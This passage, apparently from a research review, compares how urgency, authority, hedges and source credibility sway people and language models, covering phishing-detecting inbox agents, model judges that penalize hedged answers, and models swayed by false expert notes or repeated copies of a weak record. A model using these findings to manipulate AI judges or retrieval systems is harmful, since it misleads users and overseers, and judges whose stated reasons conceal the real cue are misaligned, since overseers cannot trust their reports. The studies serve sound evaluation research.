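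In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six general-purpose models as inbox assistants that could take actions such as replying, clicking a link, archiving and reporting. All six chose a safe action for every phishing email from older public collections. Those emails date largely from the 2000s and have long been available online, so the models may have seen some of them in pretraining. In a separate set of 180 evaluations, overt authority and urgency were correlated with fewer missed detections, but this does not show that the wording itself led to the emails' detection.

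### Why a deadline can both prompt and warn

In *Many phish in the 𝒞*, email recipients sometimes deliberate about whether a message is malicious and sometimes act out of routine. A fraudulent email can trigger that routine if it looks like part of the normal flow of work.

The deliberating reader weighs four quantities: the benefit of opening a genuine email, the cost of quarantining a genuine one, the benefit of quarantining a malicious one and the cost of opening a malicious one. If p is the probability that the email is malicious, opening it is the better choice when

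(1 − p) × (benefit of opening genuine mail + cost of quarantining it) > p × (benefit of quarantining malicious mail + cost of opening it)

A deadline can affect both sides of this comparison. If the email is genuine, a deadline makes ignoring it more harmful, which raises the left side. If fraudsters use deadlines more often than honest senders do, a deadline also makes the email more likely to be malicious, which raises p and favours caution.

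Suppose that a deadline is three times as common in phishing as in genuine email, and that 2 in every 100 emails reaching an employee are phishing. The odds that a given email is phishing are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A deadline raises them to 3 to 49, a probability of about 6%. The email is still genuine 94% of the time, and ignoring it may mean missing a real deadline. Opening it is still the better choice unless opening a phishing email would do more than about 16 times as much harm as ignoring a genuine one. Fraud that leads to a stolen password may well do that much harm.

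Suppose the same employee joins an experiment in which half of the emails are phishing. The odds that an email is phishing start at 1 to 1, and the deadline raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Ignoring a genuine email in the experiment leads only to one wrong answer, so the employee should call the message phishing. The deadline is equally strong evidence in both settings, but the right response differs because the share of fraud and the consequences of each mistake differ.

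A reader acting out of routine may not consider p, in which case the deadline is only a reason to deal with the email soon. Some of the field evidence fits this account. Sommestad and Karlzén describe a test with an email about a missed voice call, which people who had missed a call found more believable. When an email matched what people were doing at work, they concentrated on its compelling parts instead of the signs of deception. In another experiment, 18–19% of people who had clicked a link in a genuine information email later fell for phishing, compared with 14–17% of the whole group. This may be because people who act on more of their email also act on more fraudulent email, although personality could also explain the difference.

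The threefold figure for deadlines is invented, and real figures are hard to find. Khadka (2024), in *Persuasion and Phishing*, examined 200 phishing emails from a public archive and found authority in 116, scarcity in 68 and social proof in only 7. These counts alone cannot show how much suspicion each cue deserves, because genuine emails also contain bank names and due dates.

Chen and colleagues compared phishing with legitimate email by scoring messages for pairs of Cialdini's principles, such as authority together with scarcity. In emails written by people, every pair they reported was stronger in phishing, though the differences were small to moderate. In emails written by language models, most of the differences disappeared or reversed, partly because the models' legitimate emails were also full of persuasive wording. The human-written and model-written emails came from different sources,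 so authorship may not be the only reason the results differed. But if the pattern holds, persuasive wording will become a less reliable warning sign as more honest senders use models to write their email.

### How much of the difference comes from the task

If the task explained everything, people and language models with the same job would respond to a cue in the same way. The evidence on urgency and scarcity comes fairly close to this for people who are looking for fraud, but the evidence on authority does not:

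| Reader and task | Authority | Urgency or scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| People handling an inbox | Results conflict | More responses in some studies, no clear difference in others |
| People looking for fraud | Makes fraud harder to spot when used alone | Makes fraud easier to spot |
| Language models handling an inbox | Goes with fewer missed detections | Goes with fewer missed detections |

Scarcity and urgency affect people roughly as the task account predicts: they can attract responses from someone working through an inbox, but they give fraud away to someone looking for it. Another experiment, in *Creative Persuasion*, supports only part of this account. Participants handled emails that other participants had written in the role of attackers. An authoritative tone made people more likely to respond immediately, while deadlines did not predict success either way. So in an inbox, a deadline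 may stop giving fraud away without necessarily attracting responses.

By contrast, people who are looking for fraud do not reliably treat authority as a warning sign, and in two of the experiments it made their judgments worse. One plausible reason is that security courses teach people to notice pressure, such as a deadline, whereas a bank's name or a manager's title gives a suspicious reader an answer to their first question, which is who sent the email. Authority may arouse suspicion only when it comes with other signs of pressure, as in the experiment that combined it with scarcity.

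The task alone does not easily explain the language models' behavior either. Tan and colleagues gave them the job of an inbox assistant, yet they still handled emails more safely when the wording showed overt authority and urgency. Despite their assigned job, the models may treat every email partly as a test for fraud, because their developers train them to refuse harmful requests and because the list of possible actions included reporting the message. A model also has no other commitments pressing on its time, which is one of the conditions that can make a deadline work on a person.

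The most direct evidence on whether written scenarios predict susceptibility to phishing comes from studies that tested the same people on scenarios and with a simulated phishing email in their own inbox. Sommestad and Karlzén found three such tests, and performance on the scenarios was related to real susceptibility in only one. One possible explanation is that people rely on different habits when they look for fraud on paper and when they handle mail at work. Another is that a few emails are too crude a measure of susceptibility, since a person may miss a phishing email because they are on holiday.

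A cleaner test would give comparable readers the same emails and change only the instruction, from "deal with these messages" to "find the fraudulent ones". None of the experiments described here did this while also varying the cues. This is difficult with people, because those told to deal with the messages must get no hint that they are being tested. With a language model, the experimenter can change one sentence of the instructions and run the same inbox again.

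## Certainty words and hedges

"This kettle will definitely save you time" and "I think this kettle will save you time" make the same promise with different degrees of confidence. The firmer version usually persuades people more, although some hedges don't seem to make the speaker less persuasive. With language models, the effect depends on where the word appears. Older models answered questions better when the prompt contained a hedge than when it contained a certainty word, but many models used as judges give an answer a lower score if it contains a hedge.

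### Powerless language

*How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger) traces the research on hedges back to the courtroom. The anthropologist William O'Barr examined more than 150 hours of testimony and found that defendants and ordinary witnesses hedged more than judges and expert witnesses. Researchers call this style powerless language, and they usually include hesitations ("um") and tag questions ("isn't it?" at the end of a statement) in it. In later experiments, witnesses who spoke this way seemed less credible, and a meta-analysis by Burrell and Koper (1998) found that powerless language tends to reduce persuasion.

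Most of these experiments, like Hosman and colleagues' on parking fees, changed several features at once. Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) tested the features separately and found that hedges, hesitations and tag questions each lowered persuasion when the message mattered to the audience. This fits poorly with a simple version of the two-route theory, in which cues lose influence as people think harder. A hesitant style may make careful readers think worse of the arguments themselves, which could explain the result.

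Blankenship and Holtgraves did not say how credible the speaker was, but Blankenship and Craig (2007) varied this in *Language and persuasion*. They gave 154 psychology students an editorial in favour of compulsory examinations for final-year students. Its arguments were strong or weak, and it contained either five tag questions or none. Half the students read that the author was the dean of the university, and half that the author was a local high-school student.

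When the author was the high-school student, tag questions lowered the proposal's average rating from 5.46 to 4.48 on a nine-point scale, for strong and weak arguments alike. When the author was the dean, tag questions made the quality of the arguments matter. Strong arguments scored 5.87 and weak ones 3.68 with tag questions, compared with 4.62 and 4.43 without them. Blankenship and Craig argue that readers take "isn't it?" as self-doubt from a teenager but as a challenge from a dean, and that the challenge makes them check the arguments. If so, tag questions help a credible speaker with strong arguments and hurt one with weak arguments.

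The experiment had only about 19 students in each group, though. These readers also didn't see the dean as much of an authority. They rated the dean's credibility 4.44 out of 9 and the high-school student's 3.78.

### Which hedges cost a speaker influence

Some experiments on hedges alone have found that they make a message less persuasive, while others have found no effect. Oba and Berger suspected that researchers had been lumping together hedges that work differently. One earlier experiment, for example, had used "probably" and "possibly" in the same text as if they were interchangeable. Oba and Berger proposed that a hedge's effect depends on how likely it makes the claim sound and whether it presents the opinion as the speaker's own ("it seems to me") or leaves it impersonal ("it seems").

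In two of their six studies, participants chose which of two articles to read. One would take longer for the same pay, but it came with a comment that supposedly came from an earlier participant. Each study had 111 participants, divided among three versions of the comment:

| Comment | Chose the longer article, study 2A | Chose the longer article, study 2B |
|---|---|---|
| "This will be a great article" | 63% | 68% |
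| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% | – |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% | – |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | – | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | – | 44% |

The odds of choosing the longer article were about seven times as high after "I believe" as after "I guess". Neither "I believe" nor "looks to me like" did reliably worse than the comment with no hedge. But with fewer than 40 people per version, the studies could easily have missed a modest disadvantage. The gap between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

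A study of 400 people gave firmer support for both properties. Participants imagined hearing that a product, such as a blender, would be excellent, then rated how good it seemed and how likely they were to buy it. On a seven-point scale, products described with "I'd argue" or "arguably" averaged 4.91, against 4.25 for those described with the weaker "it feels like" or "it feels to me like". The personal versions averaged 4.86 and the impersonal ones 4.38. People also thought the speaker sounded more confident in the more persuasive versions, and this perceived confidence statistically accounted for the whole effect. But the same people rated both the speaker and the product, so a good impression of one may have raised the rating of the other.

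Confident wording made more difference when the speaker knew the subject. In another study, 527 people considered a used car. When the speaker was a trusted mechanic, "Almost certainly, this car is in good shape" persuaded them more than "It feels like this car is in good shape" (4.88 against 4.53). When the speaker knew little about cars, the two versions were about equally persuasive (3.64 and 3.68).

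That is a sensible way to read a hedge if mechanics say "almost certainly" more often about good cars than about bad ones. The effect of "to me" is harder to justify, because it is reasonable only if people use the phrase for the opinions they are surest of, which the participants apparently assumed.

### Experts who sound unsure

Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported an exception to the advantage of sounding sure. In their three experiments, non-experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, while experts were more persuasive when they expressed doubt. The researchers attributed this to incongruity, the mismatch between a speaker's expertise and how sure they sound.

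Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated one of the experiments, about a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 participants. Sounding certain raised an expert's persuasiveness by 0.28 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.52) and a non-expert's by 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.34). The original result predicts that experts become less persuasive when they sound certain, but here they became more persuasive. Across both kinds of speaker, certainty had a small advantage of 0.18 standard deviations. Varying the reason the speaker gave for being sure or unsure made no clear difference.

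This failure to replicate is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the result for the dean's tag questions too. That result also depends on a credible speaker gaining from a phrase that usually signals doubt, and it comes from a much smaller sample.

Some readers prefer a measured tone. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The preference disappeared when the situation left little room for doubt. This preference may be good judgment, since an advisor who is sure about an unpredictable outcome has probably misunderstood it.

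A hedge hurts when it makes the claim sound improbable or leaves nobody responsible for it, and it hurts most when the speaker's confidence would have carried weight. A firm hedge in the speaker's own name, such as "I believe", does little harm. The case that hedges can help is weaker, and is limited to credible speakers with strong arguments and to readers who distrust people who are too sure.

### Three effects on a language model

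Researchers have put certainty words and hedges in front of language models in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse because each measures something different:

- Accuracy: a question ends with the start of an answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I'm certain it's…". The model finishes the sentence, and the researcher checks whether the answer is right.
- Grading: the model reads someone else's finished answer, such as "I'm not sure, but it's Paris", and marks it.
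- Agreement: a user says "I'm certain it's Lyon", and the researcher checks whether the model goes along with it.

A model that grades hedged answers harshly may still answer well after a hedge, and neither result shows whether it gives in to a confident user.

### Answering after "I'm certain it's"

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, wrote 50 openings that expressed certainty or hedged, and added them to trivia questions from four collections. They worked mainly with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it was given. It answered 47% of questions correctly after hedges and 40% after certainty wording. Accuracy varied far more between individual openings. On questions about capital cities, it was 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many others.

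Factive verbs such as "realize" and "know", which treat what follows as established fact, accounted for most of the gap, but "I'm certain it's" also did badly. In one collection, accuracy was 42% after that opening, 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% for the question alone, so the hedge also lowered accuracy, though by less. Only a few openings beat the question alone, including "Online says it's", at 66%.

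Zhou and colleagues ruled out unusual phrasing as the reason certainty made the model less accurate, because how predictable an opening was had almost no correlation with accuracy. Hedges also didn't make the model more confident in its correct answers, which generally got slightly less probability after a hedge than after a certainty word.

They then searched the Pile, a public collection of text for pretraining. Part of it comes from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people post questions and others answer them. They counted a few phrases in each kind of post:

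| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The phrase "I'm sure" came from people asking for help, who often used it to admit that they were lost ("I'm sure it's a simple error"). The people who knew the answer hedged, often out of politeness ("I think this should work for you"). A model that has learned this pattern may continue "I'm sure it's" the way a confused person would.

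The model also gave the right answer less probability after an opening with "100%" than after the same opening with "90%" in 21 of 28 comparisons. In the Pile, people often write "100%" to express doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Of 100 uses that Zhou and colleagues read, 22 expressed uncertainty and only three expressed complete certainty.

These counts fit the result but do not prove the explanation, since nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether the effect went away. The effect may also be partly due to awkward phrasing. "We realize it's" is a strange way to begin the answer to a trivia question, and it is naturally followed by "a difficult question" rather than the answer.

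The finding is best treated as a result about older models. Even in 2023, the gap was smaller in GPT-4, at 2.9 points (82.2% after hedges and 79.3% after certainty words), than in GPT-3, at 7.6 points (46.8% and 39.2%). People now mostly ask a model for an answer instead of giving it half a sentence to finish. None of the later experiments described here repeated the test on a current model. Those experiments were about grading, where hedges usually do more harm than certainty words.

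### Grading a hedged answer

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test that includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer comes in a plain version, a version with a certainty phrase such as "I am confident that", and a version with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The model judge sees the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and marks it correct or incorrect. For the 844 correct answers that GPT-4 had written, these are the shares that each judge accepted:

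| Model judge | Plain | With certainty phrase | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Right and wrong answers were hedged alike in this test, so a hedge was no evidence of whether an answer was right, and the judges had the reference answer anyway. GPT-4o still rejected almost one in five correct answers with hedges that it had accepted without them. Unlike the other judges, GPT-4-turbo became slightly more lenient. None of the five favored answers with certainty phrases, and three accepted somewhat fewer correct answers that contained one.

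The same habit can make a model look like a better judge than it is if only wrong answers are counted. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's wrong answers in their plain form and 87.2% when they contained a hedge, but only because hedges made it reject more right and wrong answers alike.

GPT-4o was less affected when it had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Adding a hedge to the right answer lowered its accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%. In the same comparison, Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Hedges can also change which of two models a judge prefers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. With hedges added to its answers, GPT-4o won only 22.8%.

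Certainty phrases and hedges barely affected human graders' accuracy. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers against reference answers. They were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers, 87.3% on those with certainty phrases and 87.0% on those with hedges. The sample is small, but people and models did the same task, and only the models were clearly swayed. This does not contradict Oba and Berger, whose participants had no reference answer and had to decide how much to trust a stranger.

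A job interviewer is in much the same position as those participants. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models scored interview answers written in a confident or a hedged style. The confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610, and every model scored the confident style higher. Penalizing hedges is less clearly a mistake here, because a candidate who hedges may know less. But it is unfair to candidates who hedge out of habit or politeness, as the people answering questions on Stack Exchange did.

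*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) still found the effect, but its size depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Making one candidate answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by 4 to 11 percentage points under ordinary instructions, by 8 to 14 under the most vulnerable instructions and by at most 2 under the most resistant. Under the most vulnerable instructions, 50% to 70% of the judges' written explanations also followed the cue, so reading them would not reliably reveal the problem.

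Some recent tests can't show whether a judge rewards certainty or penalizes doubt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs an assertive wrong answer with a hedged right one, so either bias would produce the same error. EMBER's plain versions make it possible to distinguish the two, and there the problem was the penalty for doubt.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that model judges have almost stopped favouring answers because of their position, which was once their best-known bias. Authority markers and emotional tone still affect the 2026 models, and the improvement may not extend to hedges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases, including assertiveness, and reports severe bias in most of the judges it examines. It finds that even strong judges remain highly susceptible to several of the twelve.

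### Agreeing with a confident user

There is much less evidence on whether a model agrees more readily with a user who sounds certain. The openings in Zhou and colleagues' experiment proposed no answer, so the model's lower accuracy after "I'm certain it's" did not come from agreeing with the user.

EMBER comes closer, because its certainty phrases express confidence in a particular answer, but they did not persuade the judges. Llama-3-8B accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers without a certainty phrase and 38% with one, while GPT-4o's figures hardly changed. These judges were checking another model's answers against a reference, though. A chatbot trained to please its users may respond differently when a user insists.

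Claims of authority do sway models. Kumar and Chopra's misleading notes flipped many correct answers, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case where the model could check the facts itself. A model judge confirmed that an attempt to move a database had transferred all 200 rows. It still marked the attempt as a failure, with a score of 0.70 instead of 0.99, because of a false note from a supposed expert.

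That note tested deference to an expert, not the effect of firm wording. To isolate the effect of certainty, an experimenter could have a user propose the same answer with "I think", with "I'm certain" and with neither phrase. The proposed answer would be right in half of the conversations and wrong in the other half. If "I'm certain" raised agreement equally for right and wrong answers, the model would be responding to tone alone.

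### Certainty in what models write

People also read certainty words written by language models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model, or a person paid for succeeding. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and did not know whether their partner was human.

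When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for a human partner. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues looked for reasons for Claude's lead by counting several kinds of words in the chats. Claude used more words at the extreme of a scale, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them succeeded more often. These words statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of the roughly 8-point lead. Claude also hedged less than people did, but hedging did not predict success. That fits Oba and Berger's complaint about earlier work, because the count grouped "maybe", "probably" and "in my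 opinion" together.

Nobody assigned these words at random, so their link to persuasion is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes "I believe" to "I guess". Claude wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the humans, and used longer sentences and harder vocabulary. The link may come from another feature of its style that accompanies words like "completely". A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, suggests that confident wording is not enough. DeepSeek used these extreme words even more often than Claude, and they were again associated with successful persuasion, but overall it was not reliably more persuasive than the human partners.

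Claude's advantage also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question by about one point with each question after that. It shrank fastest when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz takers had once stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference (60.0% before and 59.1% after).

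## Experts, institutions and citations

A credible source makes a message somewhat more persuasive, especially to people who know little about the subject. Language models also favour experts and institutions, sometimes far more strongly than people do. Models acting as judges sometimes drop a conclusion they have just confirmed because of a note that an expert disagrees. But repeating an anonymous claim can make a model choose it over a government record.

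### How much a credible source adds

*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 data sets from 4,502 people. In each, some people received a message from a credible source and others from one with little credibility. Immediately afterwards, the credible-source group agreed with the message more, by 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical method. At the smaller figure, a random person from that group would agree more than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. About two weeks later, on average, the difference had fallen to 0.21 or 0.23 standard deviations.

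Individual results varied widely around this average. In an experiment by Hovland and Weiss (1951), the credible source's advantage was 0.83 for an article about atomic submarines and 0.03 for one about the future of cinemas. Four weeks later, the advantage for the submarine article had fallen to 0.17.

The pooled figures probably overstate what "experts recommend" adds to a product description. Kumkale and colleagues compared good sources with poor ones, whereas the alternative to "experts recommend" is a description that names no source. They also left out experiments in which participants did not find one source more credible than the other.

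Wilson and Sherrell (1993) reported a much larger effect in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*. Whether the source was an expert explained an average of 16% of the variation in persuasion, compared with an average of 9% across all kinds of source differences. For two groups of equal size, 16% corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the figure from Kumkale and colleagues. But Wilson and Sherrell averaged over studies that reported significant findings, which leaves out experiments in which the source made little difference, so the smaller estimate is the better guide.

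Citing a source for a fact affects persuasion less than changing who delivers the whole message. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* includes 13 comparisons between messages that differed only in whether they identified their sources. Identifying sources had an average correlation with persuasion of 0.073 (95% confidence interval 0.018 to 0.128), or about 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the messages cited good sources. Only a few experiments varied the quality of the sources, and their results conflict. In one, citing poor sources seemed to persuade less than citing none, and in another it persuaded more.

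*The effect of characteristics of source credibility on consumer behaviour* (Ismagilova, Slade and Rana, 2020) combined 20 papers on online reviews and found that a reviewer's expertise and trustworthiness affected whether readers intended to buy.

### What the reader already knows

Kumkale and colleagues also sorted the experiments by whether participants probably had an opinion on the topic already, and by how much they probably knew about it. People would have had an opinion on gun control, for example, but not on a fictitious product. These are the credible source's advantages straight after the message, in standard deviations:

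| | Little or moderate knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Earlier opinion | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Knowledge made a reliable difference only for people without an earlier opinion. Repetition had a similar effect in this group. The credible source's advantage was 0.78 when people received the message once and 0.53 when they received it several times, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. Kumkale and colleagues concluded that people rely on the source when they have little other information. A shopper looking at an unfamiliar brand of kettle is in a similar position.

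The effect also faded fastest in people who had no opinion and little knowledge, falling from 0.75 to 0.35. The effect of messages with no source information fell by only 0.07 over a similar interval. This fits the two-route theory's prediction that opinions formed from a simple cue do not last.

The theory's prediction that expertise matters less when a topic affects people personally has weaker support. In the 1981 experiment on compulsory examinations, the expert source mattered much less to students whom the examination would affect. But among people with an earlier opinion, Kumkale and colleagues found almost the same advantage for topics of low relevance (0.31) and high relevance (0.33). Their comparison is less direct because it compares different experiments on different topics, while the 1981 researchers varied relevance by changing only the examination's starting date. The results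 on knowledge have the same weakness, since no experimenter made some participants more knowledgeable than others.

### Two records that disagree

A chatbot that searches the web or a company's files before answering may find two documents that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which document a model follows when the two come from different sources. They used 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other things, which no model could have learned about in pretraining, and altered one fact at a time to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting records. For example, one record might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

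The sources were invented too. A record came from a government agency, a local newspaper, a named person or a social media user such as @GrantedMortal7505. Each of 13 open-weight models saw the two records as tables and had to answer A or B. Schuster and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each letter and calculated

source preference = P(A, with both sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

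where P(A) is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 52% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A comes from the registry and B from a social media user. The source preference is then 18 percentage points in the registry's favour. The subtraction removes any tendency to pick that answer anyway. Many models also tended to pick whichever table stood in a particular position, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

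Every model favoured a record with a source over one marked "No source available". When both records had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked both institutions (government and newspapers) above both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). Overall, government ranked first and newspapers second. Rewording the instructions did not change this overall ranking, although with one wording only 9 models ranked both institutions above the individuals. The size of the preference depended on the pairing. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured a government record over one with no source by 29.6 points, but over a social media user's record by only 3.4 points.

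Among sources of the same type, all the models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The newspapers' advantage disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, so the models were not just responding to large numbers.

Academic titles had only a weak effect, however. "Prof. Evan Mason" had a slight advantage over "Mr. Jared Baker" in most models. That may be sensible, because a professor has no special knowledge of Sarah Kim's birthday.

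Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favored the same source as it had when choosing between records, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it favored the other source. A developer who wants to know which sources a model follows therefore has to test it on conflicting documents.

In another version, the models could answer "Can't be answered", which is the best response when two equally plausible records have no source. Qwen2.5-32B gave this option an average probability of 59%, but most models gave it very little, and the three OLMo-2 models gave it 1% or less. Naming the sources made little difference to most models.

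### When the weaker source appears twice

Preferring the government record is reasonable here, because registries probably get more dates of birth right than anonymous users do. Suppose that the registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 70% of the time, and that exactly one of the two dates is correct. The odds for the registry's date are then 0.95 × 0.30 to 0.05 × 0.70, a probability of 89%. This falls to 78% if a second user independently gives the same date as the first, but it should stay at 89% if the first user posts the same record again.

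The models did something quite different. Schuster and colleagues set a government record against a claim from social media in three ways:

| The competing claim | Average change in source preference | Source the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

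Adding a second user had little effect when the table appeared only once, but adding a second copy of the table had a large effect even without a second user. Of the three responses, only the small change for one table with two names resembles the calculation above. Repeating a record with no source also made most models favour it over a record with a source.

An instruction to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. So someone who wants a chatbot to give a false answer may not need a respectable source if they can get the same claim into several of the documents it retrieves.

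People also find repeated statements more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Schuster and colleagues cite an experiment in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. Kumkale and colleagues found that the source had less effect after repeated messages, but this is a less certain parallel because those messages contained arguments, and hearing them again gave people another chance to think, whereas a second copy of a table adds nothing to think about.

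These experiments used models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, and the models had to choose a letter without reasoning first. A newer model that can write out its reasoning might detect that two tables are identical.

### A physician's answer and a student's

Models also meet bare opinions, with a job title as the only reason to believe them. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once alone and eight times with an added line in which someone endorsed an answer. The endorser had one of four levels of expertise and was right in half of the versions. These are the results on one set of medical questions for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model:

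| Who endorsed an answer | Model's accuracy if the endorser was right | Model's accuracy if the endorser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The physician's opinion had by far the largest effect. When the physician was wrong, the model also became more confident than it had been with no endorsement, so its confidence was no help in detecting the mistake. Strangely, the model did worse when the first-year student was right than when the student was wrong. Perhaps the model had learned that texts often quote a beginner's answer to correct it, but Mammen and colleagues did not test this.

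The model still has reason to consider a physician's opinion, despite the drop to 18.7%. Based on the figures in the table, the opinion raises the model's overall accuracy if the physician is right more than about 48% of the time. A physician who is right 80% of the time would raise it from 54% to about 78%. The experiment made the physician wrong half the time, which removed nearly all of the benefit. Deferring to a title is more dangerous when anyone can write "a board-certified physician thinks" in a prompt, because the phrase is then weak evidence that a physician is speaking.

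Deferring made even more sense for three of the other models, which answered only 25% to 28% of these questions correctly with no endorsement, about what guessing among four options would give. But a wrong endorsement could still lower the scores of more accurate models. Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 69.5% with no endorsement to 31.6% when the physician endorsed a wrong answer.

Mammen and colleagues found that influence generally grew with expertise, with some exceptions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B got 25.1% of the algebra questions right with a professor's endorsement, whether the professor was right or wrong. The researchers also concluded that reasoning models remain susceptible, but their evidence is weak. They read the answer probabilities directly without having the models generate text, so the reasoning models apparently could not work through a question first.

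Job titles had a much larger effect here than in the experiment with conflicting records. One likely reason is that a physician's training is relevant to a medical question, while a professor's title is not relevant to a stranger's birthday. Another is that the physician's opinion was the only one in the prompt, while the record from "Prof. Evan Mason" conflicted with one from another named person. An experiment that put a physician and a professor of law on opposite sides of a medical question could show how much the relevance of the title matters.

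### Labels on answers to be graded

When a model judge compares two answers, the text to be judged is in front of it, so a label that says who wrote each one should matter less. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of explanations from the website Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all of them. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as the work of a human and the other as the work of an unknown source, for example, and then swapped the labels. The verdict shift is the difference in how often the judge chose the first text, in percentage points:

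| Judge and texts | Human or unknown source | Human or language model | Language model or unknown source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, stories | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, explanations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 6 | 22 | 5 |

In every comparison, the shift favoured the label named first in the column heading. With 100 pairs, a shift of 4 points is four verdicts and could easily be chance. The consistent direction is better evidence than any one of the smaller figures.

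Marioriyad and colleagues tested an "expert" label only with GPT-4o, on the explanations, and only against an unknown source. GPT-4o chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it had the expert label and 44% when the second one had it, a shift of 18 points. The researchers therefore rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. Expert's place above human is less certain than the rest of the ranking, because no judge had to choose between explanations with those two labels. It is also unclear how much of the 18-point shift comes from rewarding the expert and how much from penalizing the unknown source, since they report no verdicts on unlabelled pairs.

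Both judges preferred human authors to language models much more strongly for stories than for explanations. Some deference to experts is defensible for explanations, because a judge may be unable to check every fact and an expert is more likely to get them right, but a story doesn't depend on facts the judge can't check.

None of the judges' written reasons mentioned the labels. They referred instead to qualities such as clarity and completeness. The omission may not be surprising, because the instructions asked only for a brief explanation, but someone reading the reasons would have had no sign that the label had affected the verdict.

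### An expert against the facts

Deference is hardest to defend when the judge can check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four judges on five sets of computer and web-search tasks. One of them was the judge that marked a complete database transfer as failed because of a false expert note. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files, and automatic tests supplied the right verdicts.

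Each judge first assessed the same work three times. The researchers then added a note in which a domain expert confidently contradicted the judge's majority verdict, and ran the judge three more times. The false notes overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every set of tasks, and 40% of them in the worst case.

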